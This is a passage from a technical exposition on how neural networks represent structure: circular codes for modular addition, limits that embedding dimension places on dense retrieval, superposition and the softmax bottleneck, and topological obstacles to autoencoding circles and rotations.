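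### Addition as rotation

Suppose the network places each number *k* on a circle at an angle of 360*k*/97 degrees, so that neighbouring numbers are 3.71° apart. Then 60 is at 222.68° and 50 is at 185.57°. These angles add up to 408.25°, which is a full turn plus 48.25°, the angle for 13. Adding the angles works because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle, just as adding 97 leads back to the same number in the task.

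The network can choose an answer by scoring each candidate with the cosine of the angle between its position and the total. The correct answer gets the highest score.

The network could also multiply every angle by 5, so that neighbouring numbers are 18.6 degrees apart instead of 3.71 and the numbers go around the circle five times. Each number still has its own place because 97 is prime, and addition is still rotation. The multiplier is called the circle's frequency. There are 48 distinct frequencies, because multipliers that add up to 97, such as 5 and 92, give mirror images of the same arrangement.

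### The circle and neural collapse

Research on classifiers suggests a different arrangement. In *neural collapse*, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, a classifier that keeps training long after fitting its data represents all the examples of a class almost identically. The class averages also end up equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. This shape, called a simplex, needs K − 1 dimensions for K classes. With 97 classes, it would fill 96 dimensions, and every pair of classes would be 90.6 degrees apart.

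Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) explain in *Beyond Neural Collapse* why a network might form a two-dimensional circle instead of the simplex. The simplex separates the classes better, so it has a lower loss (the error that training reduces). But as the number of classes grows, this advantage approaches log I₀(1/τ), where I₀ is a Bessel function and τ is a temperature that is lower when the network's scores are more spread out. At τ = 1, the limit is 0.236.

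The circle's advantage is its lower regularization penalty. Weight decay on two layers that multiply together acts like a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values, which measure how strongly the product uses each independent direction. For K classes represented by vectors of length 1, this sum is √(2K) for the circle and √(K(K − 1)) for the simplex. With 97 classes, the sums are 13.93 and 96.50.

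The circle therefore has the lower total when the penalty's strength exceeds 0.236/82.57, or about 0.00286. Doubling the number of classes, K, roughly doubles the saving but hardly changes the loss, so the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/K.

The limit on the simplex's advantage holds as the number of classes grows, but not as the network becomes more confident. At τ = 1, the circle gives the correct answer a probability of 2.2% and the simplex gives it 2.8%, so neither resembles a trained network. At τ = 0.1, the circle gives it 8% and the simplex 99.6%, and the penalty must be about ten times stronger than at τ = 1 for the circle to do better than the simplex.

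### Classifier weights organize first

The network learns a vector, called an *embedding*, for each input number. Earlier studies had noticed that the classifier weights, which produce the scores for the answers, form a clear pattern before the embeddings do. Tan and colleagues explain that this happens because each training example adjusts the weights for all 97 answers, but only the embeddings of the numbers it contains. The corrections to the embeddings also pass through the classifier weights. Once those weights lie in a plane, the corrections can move the embeddings only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks any part of them outside it.

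The explanation for the arrangement within the plane assumes that the hidden layer approximately adds the two embeddings. The sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them, so its angle is half the sum of their angles. The embeddings must therefore go around the circle twice as fast as the classifier weights, at 7.42° per step. For example, 60 and 50 add to 13 modulo 97. Their embeddings are at 85.36° and 11.13°, and the direction halfway between them is 48.25°, which is the direction of the classifier weights for 13.

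This simple addition fails for about half of all pairs. For 60 + 10, the embeddings are at 85.36° and 74.23°, so their sum points to 79.79°. But the classifier weights for 70 point in the opposite direction, to 259.79°. A working network has to correct this with its nonlinear units, a step the additive model leaves out.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described a way to make this correction. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found what seemed to be two algorithms. The "clock" algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two embeddings, using identities such as

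cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

to find the total angle. The "pizza" algorithm averages the embeddings, which gives a point inside the circle, and uses absolute values to treat opposite directions as the same. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for candidate *c* is

- clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and has no clear direction.

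In one network whose attention was fixed, so that it always combined the inputs in the same way, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. As Zhong and colleagues increased the role of learned attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only when learned attention played a larger role. All of these networks answered perfectly, so they seemed to contradict the idea that a task determines how networks solve it.

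Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same family of shapes. They examined groups of first-layer units that share a frequency. Before the nonlinearity, each unit's value is roughly

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two input numbers, and φ and φ′ are shifts particular to that unit. If the shifts are independent, the group's activity fills four dimensions and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circle for each input. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the activity forms a flat disc, which is the torus after a linear projection that adds the two circles together.

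Networks with fixed or learned attention produced discs, as did one of the original "clock" networks, which the researchers downloaded and re-examined. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the group they examined. Only networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of combined, kept the full torus.

This is good evidence that the networks don't use two unrelated algorithms, but networks in the same family can still have different representations. The torus predicts the disc perfectly, while the disc predicts only half the variance of the torus, and linear CKA between ideal versions of the two is 0.71. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that networks with the two kinds of attention still differed on the original tests, though their results overlapped somewhat, and that a few units in the learned-attention networks carried a clock-like term.

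The reply also concerns networks with circular embeddings, which not all networks have. By Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Why networks use several circles

Networks with circular embeddings usually have several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

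On a single circle, neighbouring answers are only 3.71 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.998, so the correct answer's score is only 0.2% higher than its neighbour's. On a second circle with a frequency of 10, the same neighbours are 37 degrees apart, so adding the scores from both circles makes the correct answer stand out more.

Tan and colleagues assume that the classifier weights have already settled into a plane, and do not prove that training gets them there. They compare one circle only with the full simplex. Their formulas can be extended to several circles of equal size, as long as the frequencies are not closely related. The approximate values for K = 97, τ = 1 and a penalty of 0.005 are as follows.

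| Circles | Dimensions | Loss above the simplex | Regularization cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.236 | 13.93 | 0.306 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.123 | 19.70 | 0.222 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.062 | 27.86 | 0.202 |
| 48 | 96 | 0 | 96.50 | 0.482 |

At this penalty, one circle does better than the simplex, but four circles do better than either. One circle is best only when the penalty is above about 0.02. The trade-off is therefore a better explanation of why networks use few dimensions than of why they would use exactly two.

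The last row is the simplex, because 48 circles of equal size, one for each frequency, put all 97 numbers the same distance apart. The representations therefore range from a single circle, with one frequency, to the simplex of neural collapse, with all 48.

Some networks come close to the simplex end. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. Each unit settled on one frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies at similar strengths. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reports an intermediate case, in which simulated training produced several circles of equal size in perpendicular planes.

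### What varies between runs

The frequencies that a network learns depend on its random starting weights. He et al. showed that each unit starts as a mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different rates. One frequency soon dominates, and it tends to be one that starts out strong and whose incoming and outgoing weights are already nearly aligned. When the network trains on only some of the pairs, weight decay helps remove the other frequencies.

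This can make the usual measures of alignment misleading. Suppose two networks each learn a single circle, but at different frequencies. They use the same algorithm and the same shape, yet linear CKA between their embeddings is exactly 0, and linear regression cannot predict either network's embeddings from the other's. Relabelling the numbers in one network, by multiplying each by a suitable constant modulo 97, would make the match perfect.

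CKA is 0.25 when two networks each have four equally strong circles and share one frequency, and 1 when both have every frequency at equal strength. In modular addition, wider networks can therefore be more alike because they have room for more of the possible frequencies.

Yamins and Nayebi's theorems do not rule out such mismatches, because networks that use different frequencies can choose the same answers while scoring the wrong answers differently.

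Networks can also use different numbers of units for the same algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) tested many training methods on addition modulo 31, and every method that produced grokking led to the same circle-based algorithm. With a standard method, the network effectively used 154 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every unit a learning signal of equal size, that number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number of units a trained network uses is therefore a poor guide to how many the task needs.

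### Other kinds of arithmetic

Modular multiplication also arranges numbers in a circle, though not necessarily in counting order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. Multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is the second power and 4 is the fourth, so their product is the sixth, which is 1. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this was an effect of listing the numbers in their usual order.

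*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea to other mathematical groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One was the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The result of two reorderings can depend on which comes first, so describing this group fully requires larger matrices than those for rotations in a plane. The networks learned a matrix for each reordering and multiplied these matrices to combine reorderings. One network needed only 17 of the 120 dimensions available.

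The networks all used this general method across seven groups, but they did not all learn the same matrices. In 50 runs on the reordering task, most networks learned two of the possible sets of matrices, some learned more, and none learned the six-dimensional set. Simpler sets were generally, but not always, more common. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) argues from symmetry that, in its idealized setting, a given unit is equally likely to learn any of the sets. The uneven results in real networks suggest that something in ordinary training breaks this symmetry.

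### Numbers in language models

Language models learn periodic patterns for numbers without explicit training in modular addition. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 in many models. All the models, including word embeddings that predate transformers, had strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. But the same periods appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text, so finding them in a model does not show that the model has learned arithmetic structure.

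A stricter test is whether a linear classifier can read a number's last digit from its embedding. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A transformer scored 85 and a newer type of recurrent network 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance even though its component of period 10 was stronger than the transformer's. Its average embeddings for the ten last digits were far apart, but numbers with the same last digit were so spread out that the groups overlapped. Adding connections that let information skip layers solved the problem.

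The training text also mattered. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one drawn at the usual frequencies, the periodic components remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score fell from 85 to 29.

They also trained transformers only on addition. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the models handled in blocks of three, two different training methods produced the same periods and nearly perfect scores. With numbers of up to three digits, which fit in a single block, the representations varied with the training method and random seed, and the scores stayed near chance. The longer sums require the model to add modulo 1,000 within each block and carry the rest, while the shorter sums never wrap around. This fits the contravariance principle, although the important difference is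 the modular structure that the blocks impose, not simply the length of the numbers.

Changing the number base changed the periods. Training in base 10 produced periods of 2, 5 and 10, and training in base 15 produced 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the frequencies seemed arbitrary and the classifiers stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 being impossible to split, as 10 and 15 can be, into smaller factors that share no common divisor, so the task cannot be divided into smaller independent ones. That may explain why no particular period stands out, but it cannot be what prevents networks from learning circles in general, because 97 cannot be split this way either.

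## How embedding dimension limits what can be represented

A circle for modular addition needs only two coordinates, so a network of ordinary width has room for several such circles. Other tasks can need more coordinates than a system has, and then no amount of training will let it solve them. The embedding dimension, which is the number of coordinates in each vector, is therefore an architecture constraint. Search systems are good for studying this constraint because they use their vectors in a very simple way.

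### Retrieval with one vector per document

Many search systems use a neural network to turn each document into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, a network turns it into a vector with the same number of coordinates, *d*, and the system returns the *k* documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query vector.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how large *d* must be if some query is to return each possible set of *k* documents out of *n*. They gave every vector a length of 1 and required a clear result, in which each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than each document outside it. The number γ is called the margin. They proved that

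d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where (n choose k) is the number of different sets.

The proof counts how many queries fit into the space. Let S and T be two different sets, with queries u_S and u_T. Pick a document *i* that is in S but not T, and a document *j* that is in T but not S. The first query scores *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the second scores *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Adding the two inequalities gives

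(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

Since v_i and v_j have length 1, v_i − v_j has length at most 2, so u_S − u_T must have length at least 2γ. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. Volume in *d* dimensions is proportional to the radius raised to the power *d*, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the small balls fit. There is one ball for every set, so this also bounds the number of sets, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

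A collection of a million documents contains about 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets of ten. With a margin of 0.1, *d* must be at least the natural logarithm of that number divided by the natural logarithm of 11. This is 123.05 / 2.398, or about 51.3, so the embedding needs at least 52 coordinates. For a billion documents the minimum is 81, so the bound grows slowly with the size of the collection.

For sets of 100 from a million documents, the formula gives 425 coordinates, but no number of coordinates is enough to achieve the required gap of 0.2. A query cannot separate a set from the other documents by more than the distance between the average vectors of the two groups. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that, in a large collection, the largest gap achievable for every set of k documents is about 1/√k. This is 0.32 for sets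 of ten, which is above the required gap, but only 0.1 for sets of 100.

### Precision and dimension

If the gap can be arbitrarily small, the required dimension stops growing with the number of documents. The *sign rank* of a table of yes-or-no answers is the smallest dimension in which the signs of inner products can reproduce the table. For the table of all sets of *k* documents, the sign rank is 2k + 1 once there are more than 3k documents.

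A polynomial shows why five coordinates are enough for pairs. Number the documents and give document *t* the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The coordinates of a query are then the coefficients of a polynomial, and its inner product with a document is the polynomial's value at *t*. To return documents 3 and 7, use

1 − (t − 3)²(t − 7)².

This equals 1 at 3 and 7 and is negative at every other whole number. The same method works for any pair and any number of documents.

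This construction requires very high precision. The fourth power of a million is 10²⁴, so scaling the vectors to length 1 leaves almost no gap between right and wrong answers. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a better-spaced version. For pairs from a million documents, it guarantees a margin of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, while an ordinary 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits.

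Dimension and precision therefore jointly limit retrieval. Okajima and Yoshida (2026), in *What Limits Does Quantization Place on Dense Top-k Retrieval*, found that if each coordinate has B bits, the product of B and *d* must grow in proportion to k log n. A simple version of this result for queries follows from counting, because there are only 2 to the power Bd possible query vectors and each set needs a different one. In the example with 2.8 × 10⁵³ sets, a query needs at least 178 bits, which could be 23 eight-bit coordinates or 178 one-bit coordinates.

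Bangachev and colleagues also proved that, up to a constant factor, k log(n/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient to achieve the largest possible margin. For sets of k = 10 documents, increasing the collection from a million documents to a billion multiplies the required number of dimensions by only 1.6. This helps explain why search systems with about a thousand dimensions can handle enormous collections.

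### Training the vectors directly

These theorems are about which arrangements exist, but training may not find them. To test the best case, Weller and colleagues removed the language model and gave every document and query its own freely adjustable vector. They used gradient descent to make each query return the right pair of documents, and added documents until some query no longer did.

With 4 coordinates, training could handle 10 documents. With 12 it could handle 47, and with 45 it could handle 626. A cubic curve fitted these results almost perfectly:

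n = −10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³.

Extrapolating the curve gives a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 coordinates and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues concluded that even the largest embeddings in use could not represent every combination of documents in a web-scale collection.

That extrapolation goes far beyond the 45 coordinates where the curve stops, and the curve turned out to depend on the training method. Weller and colleagues used the InfoNCE loss, which evaluates each document's score for a query relative to the scores of all the other documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which evaluates each query-document pair separately. The vectors then needed close to five coordinates, almost regardless of the number of documents, and had larger margins. The best solutions under the sigmoid loss are exactly the arrangements that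 separate right answers from wrong ones, which is not true of InfoNCE. The cubic curve is therefore evidence about what training with InfoNCE can find, but little evidence about the limit set by dimension.

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a test in ordinary language. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things one person likes, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?". Exactly two people match each query. All the matches come from the same 46 people, because 46 people make 1,035 pairs, just enough to give every query its own pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

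The table gives recall, which is the percentage of matching documents that appear among those returned.

| System | Representation of a document | LIMIT, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promptriever | One vector, 4,096 coordinates | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM 7B | One vector, 4,096 coordinates | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embeddings | One vector, 3,072 coordinates | 10.0 | 33.7 |
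| Qwen3 Embeddings | One vector, 4,096 coordinates | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Many vectors | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | Word counts | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The task is easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them together with all 46 documents. BM25 does well because the queries and documents use the same words. Its score on the small version fell by nearly 90% when the researchers replaced those words with synonyms.

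Weller and colleagues attributed the single-vector models' poor scores largely to dimension. When they cut Promptriever's vectors to 32 coordinates, its recall in the top 100 fell from 18.9% to 0.1%. But shortening vectors can also damage a model that wasn't trained for it. Their experiment with free vectors also fitted all the pairs from 46 documents into 12 coordinates, far fewer than any of these models has.

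*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more strongly. Every LIMIT query has two matches, so the sign-rank result shows that five coordinates are enough. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper relied on sign rank, and the theorem with a margin came later. That theorem doesn't support the explanation either, since even for pairs from all 50,000 documents it requires only nine coordinates at a margin of 0.1.

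The two groups also disagree about whether the models fail because LIMIT is unlike their training data. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples with different attributes, which raised recall in the top 10 to only 2.8%, and they concluded that unfamiliarity was not the problem. S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random into training and test sets and raised recall in the top 10 from about 1% to about 40%. The different splits may explain much of the disagreement. In both studies, single-vector models fell well short of solving the task.

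### Good query vectors that training does not find

*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possible causes of failure on 20 datasets, most of them more realistic than LIMIT. The researchers kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for a vector for each query that would return the right documents. The vectors they found reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets, while the query vectors produced by trained networks rarely exceeded 50%. The document vectors therefore allowed the right documents to be retrieved, but the networks had not learned to produce the query vectors needed to retrieve them.

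On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly, but its recall on new ones was only 6.8%, while a model with many vectors per document reached 99.8%. A multi-vector model can match each word of a query to its closest counterpart in the document. Jayaram (2026) proved in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that multi-vector representations also have a theoretical advantage over single vectors.

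Wikum and colleagues proved that finding the right query vectors can be very hard even when a small network could compute them. In their artificial task, each query is a list of keywords, and each bit of the answer's code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain hidden keywords. Changing one word can change the code completely. A learner that has access only to averages over many examples would need exponentially many averages to do better than guessing, and gradient descent behaves like such a learner under some conditions. A learner that can inspect individual examples could solve the same task quickly with linear algebra, so the difficulty comes from the learning method, not the embedding space.

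### The limit on output scores

The last layer of a language model has a similar limit. It multiplies a hidden vector *h*, which has *d* coordinates, by an *m* × *d* matrix W. The result, z = Wh, contains a score for each of the *m* words or word fragments in the vocabulary. Whatever the earlier layers do, z can vary in at most *d* independent directions. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

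*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) illustrates this limit with one hidden coordinate, *h*, and three outputs. Suppose the outputs are "cold", "mild" and "hot", and their scores are *h* multiplied by −2, −0.5 and 3. If *h* is positive, "hot" scores highest and "cold" lowest, and if *h* is negative, the order is reversed. No value of *h* puts "mild" first, so improving the network that computes *h* would not help.

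Two coordinates would be enough to let any word come first, because we could place all the words around a circle and point *h* at the one we want. Producing every possible ranking takes m − 1 coordinates, and so does producing every possible set of probabilities. The reason is that for any two words *i* and *j*,

log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j) · h,

where w_i is the row of W for word *i*. Softmax is nonlinear, but the logarithms of these ratios still vary in only *d* directions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 4,096 hidden coordinates, they can use 4,096 of the 99,999 directions that arbitrary probabilities would need. Yang and colleagues pointed out this *softmax bottleneck* in language models in 2018.

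A language model does not need to produce arbitrary probabilities, so these numbers exaggerate the problem. Its severity depends on how closely the probabilities of real text fit into *d* directions. Badreddine and colleagues studied a related task, predicting missing links between entries in a large database. They replaced the usual output with a mixture of several softmaxes, which avoids the limit because the logarithm of a mixture is not a linear function of *h*. Predictions improved on large, densely connected databases, and the change added far fewer parameters than widening the model would have. This is good evidence that the bottleneck hurts predictions in that task, but the harm in language models could be larger or smaller.

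### More features than dimensions

At most *d* directions in a *d*-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. The inner product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*, or 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. A standard probability argument shows that at least exp(*d*ε²/4) directions can have pairwise inner products no larger than ε in magnitude. For ε = 0.2, this gives about 28,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions and 6 × 10¹⁷ in 4,096.

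A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions by giving each one its own direction, as long as few features are active at the same time. This is called *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) demonstrated it in small trained networks. Some of these networks stored five features in two dimensions, with the features' directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

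LIMIT illustrates how superposition works and the errors it introduces. Each document lists about 48 of 1,850 possible attributes. Suppose we give every attribute a random direction, represent each document by the sum of its attributes' directions, and use one attribute's direction as the query. A document's score is then about 1 if it lists that attribute and about 0 if it doesn't, with some error because the directions of its other attributes overlap slightly with the query. With 1,024 coordinates, this error is typically √(48/1,024), or about 0.22. Among 50,000 documents, some will score too high by chance.

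| Coordinates | Irrelevant documents expected to outscore a given match |
| --- | --- |
| 512 | About 500 |
| 1,024 | About 25 |
| 2,048 | About 0.1 |
| 4,096 | Practically none |

Doubling the dimension a few times takes this simple code from useless to almost perfect. S and colleagues derived the general rule for a similar model, in which the chance of such an error falls exponentially with *d* divided by the number of attributes per document. For a multi-vector model, they could replace the number of attributes with its logarithm, which means that long lists of attributes increase the chance of error much less. The calculation also shows that the trained models used their space poorly. A random code with 4,096 coordinates would nearly solve LIMIT, while Qwen3, with the same number, had a recall of under 5% in the top 100.

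Overlap is unavoidable once there are more features than coordinates. For *n* directions in *d* dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

(n − d) / (d(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/d when *n* is much larger than *d*. Doubling the width can therefore halve the average squared interference but do no better than that.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed that this explains why larger language models have lower loss. When the paper's toy model stored only the most common features and dropped the rest, how loss fell with width depended on how common the dropped features were. When it instead stored all the features in superposition, loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width for many different distributions of features. In several families of openly available language models, the squared overlaps between word vectors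 fell at about this rate, as did the part of the loss that depends on model size.

The match is encouraging, but wider models in these families generally also have more layers and parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of width. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) treats embedding dimension as a separate variable and fits a joint law for dimension and model size, but it measures how well a model retrieves documents, not how well it predicts text.

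### When scarcity makes systems more alike

A limit on dimension rules out some arrangements of vectors but does not determine which of the remaining ones a model learns. In retrieval, we can rotate all the document and query vectors together without changing any score. If the vectors need not have length 1, we can also apply any invertible linear transformation to the document vectors and compensate by changing the query vectors, just as changes to the readout weights could compensate in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

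The polynomial construction represents any number of documents in only five coordinates, whatever order we number them in. Unlike a rotation, a change in that order changes the similarity matrix. Two systems could number the same million documents in unrelated orders, and a document's nearest neighbours in one would then usually be far from it in the other. Five dimensions is extremely few for a million documents, but the task treats all documents alike, so nothing makes the two systems use similar orders.

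Extra dimensions can make systems more alike in this task. With *n* − 1 or more coordinates, a system achieves the largest margin for every set of *k* documents (with *k* between 2 and *n* − 2) only if all *n* documents are equally far apart, so every system that achieves this margin has the same similarity matrix. With fewer coordinates, some documents have to be closer together than others, and which documents are closer can differ between systems.

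The same is true of superposition. If two networks represent the same *n* features as random directions in *d* dimensions, the linear CKA between the two sets of directions is about d/(d + n). For 10,000 features, this is about 0.09 with 1,000 dimensions and 0.29 with 4,000. The directions within each network overlap by chance, and these overlaps are larger when there are fewer dimensions.

Having few dimensions instead makes networks more similar when some information matters more to the task than the rest. Suppose a linear network has to reproduce an input with three independent parts, whose variances are 9, 4 and 1. With three hidden units, it can keep all three parts, and the task does not determine the geometry of the hidden layer. With one hidden unit, it makes the smallest error by keeping only the part with a variance of 9. Any two networks that reach this minimum have the same hidden-layer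 geometry, apart from scale.

If all three parts had the same variance, a single hidden unit could keep any one of them, or any mixture, and two equally good networks might learn unrelated representations. Modular addition resembles this case, because all 48 frequencies work about equally well. Natural images and text are probably closer to the case where the variances differ, because some features are much more common and useful than others.

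## How topology and intrinsic dimension limit an embedding

The limits on retrieval came from counting and precision. Continuous quantities can impose a further limit that extra precision does not remove. A single angle specifies the direction an animal is facing, but directions form a circle. A circle does not fit into a line, so a continuous code for direction needs at least two coordinates.

### A circle coded by one number

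Suppose an encoder gives each point on a circle of radius 1 a single number f(θ), where θ is the point's angle. Suppose also that the encoder is continuous, which means that the code never jumps as the angle changes. The difference between the codes of two opposite points is

g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°).

After half a turn the two points have swapped places, so g has the same size but the opposite sign. A continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero, so at least one pair of opposite points must share a code.

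A decoder must return the same output for both of these points. They are 2 apart, so any output is at least 1 away from one of them. This bound cannot be improved, because a decoder that always returns the centre of the circle has an error of exactly 1 everywhere.

The worst error is larger if the code has to be read as an angle. *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that some direction is then wrong by 180 degrees. Over a full turn, the true angle increases by 360 degrees while the code returns to its starting value. The gap between them therefore changes by 360 degrees, so at some point the decoded direction is opposite the true one.

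A compass bearing from 0 to 360 avoids these errors only because its value jumps at north, where bearings of 359 and 1 are two degrees apart on the compass but 358 apart as numbers. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, and points on the slope get the wrong codes.

### How many coordinates a shape needs

*Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) shows that, in general, a continuous encoder and decoder can recover every point of a manifold from ℓ coordinates if and only if the manifold embeds in ℓ-dimensional space, meaning that a copy of it fits there without tearing, touching itself or crossing itself.

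In 1944, Hassler Whitney proved that every smooth *n*-dimensional manifold embeds in 2n dimensions. Many manifolds need fewer.

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Whitney's guarantee | Fewest coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sphere (surface only) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Torus | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rotations in three dimensions | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The possible values of two independent angles, such as those of two joints that can each turn all the way round, form a torus. Coding the angles separately takes two coordinates each, or four in total. Three are enough, though, because a torus fits in three-dimensional space as the surface of a ring doughnut.

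Three angles can specify any rotation in three dimensions, and so any orientation of a solid object such as a mug. But in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) used standard results in topology to show that a continuous code for these rotations needs at least five coordinates.

This rules out quaternions, a popular code that represents each orientation with four numbers. A rotation by an angle α about the vertical axis has the quaternion (cos(α/2), 0, 0, sin(α/2)). At α = 0 this is (1, 0, 0, 0), but after a full turn, when the mug is back where it started, it is (−1, 0, 0, 0). A code that gives each orientation only one quaternion therefore has to jump somewhere during the turn.

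Zhou and colleagues proposed a continuous code with six coordinates. A rotation matrix has three perpendicular columns of length 1, so the first two determine the third. The network outputs six numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into the first two columns and calculates the third from those. The researchers also found a way to use only five coordinates, the minimum.

When Zhou and colleagues trained networks to encode and reconstruct rotations, the discontinuous codes had mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher than the continuous ones. Some rotations were still wrong by more than 170 degrees after training had converged. This problem arises only when a network has to handle the full range of rotations, because an arc of a circle, unlike the whole circle, can be embedded in a line. Zhou and colleagues mention earlier work on robot control in which a discontinuous code worked well because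 the joint angles stayed within a limited range.

### Autoencoders with too few coordinates

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer, the latent layer. Physicists have used autoencoders to look for unusual particle collisions, assuming that a network will reconstruct unfamiliar events badly. Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) showed in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* that topology can produce large reconstruction errors on ordinary inputs too.

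An autoencoder with one latent unit, trained on 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, reconstructed most of the circle well but failed around one "break point", where the squared error was about 1,000 times its typical value. Changing the network's width, depth, activation function or training algorithm did not remove the break. An autoencoder with two latent units reconstructed the circle almost perfectly.

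Spheres gave similar results. A sphere with one point missing can be flattened into a space with as many dimensions as its surface. The networks learned to do roughly this, with large errors only near the missing point.

The location of the break depended on the random starting weights and on chance during training, but when the training data were sparse in one region, the break moved there. Networks with too few coordinates may therefore be less alike than networks with enough, because part of each network's solution is arbitrary, as in retrieval. Suppose two networks each code a point on the circle by its distance from their own break point, measured in the same direction. If the breaks are on opposite sides, linear CKA between the two codes is 0.25, and the average over all possible positions is 0.2. With a second coordinate, both networks could represent the circle as a circle, and their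 CKA would then be 1.

### Extra coordinates that did not help

Adding latent units did not always solve the problem, even when there were enough for a perfect code.

- **A knotted loop.** A knot in three dimensions is still a circle, so it embeds in a plane. With two latent units, however, the network learned a loop that crossed itself, and it confused the points where the crossings occurred.
- **A torus.** The inputs had four coordinates and the latent layer had three. Some networks found the doughnut, but more often they pinched one of the torus's two circles in two places.
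- **Rotations.** The inputs were the nine entries of a rotation matrix. The error was about the same with three, four or five latent units, although five are enough in principle.

Batson and colleagues untied the knot by adding a training term that rewarded the network for placing each point at the correct angle on a flat circle. Zhou and colleagues' codes for rotations also worked because the researchers supplied the right geometry in advance. Topology can therefore show that a network has too few coordinates, but having enough does not ensure that training will find a good code. The retrieval experiments showed a similar gap between the vectors that exist and the ones that networks learn.

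### Errors that can be confined to a small region

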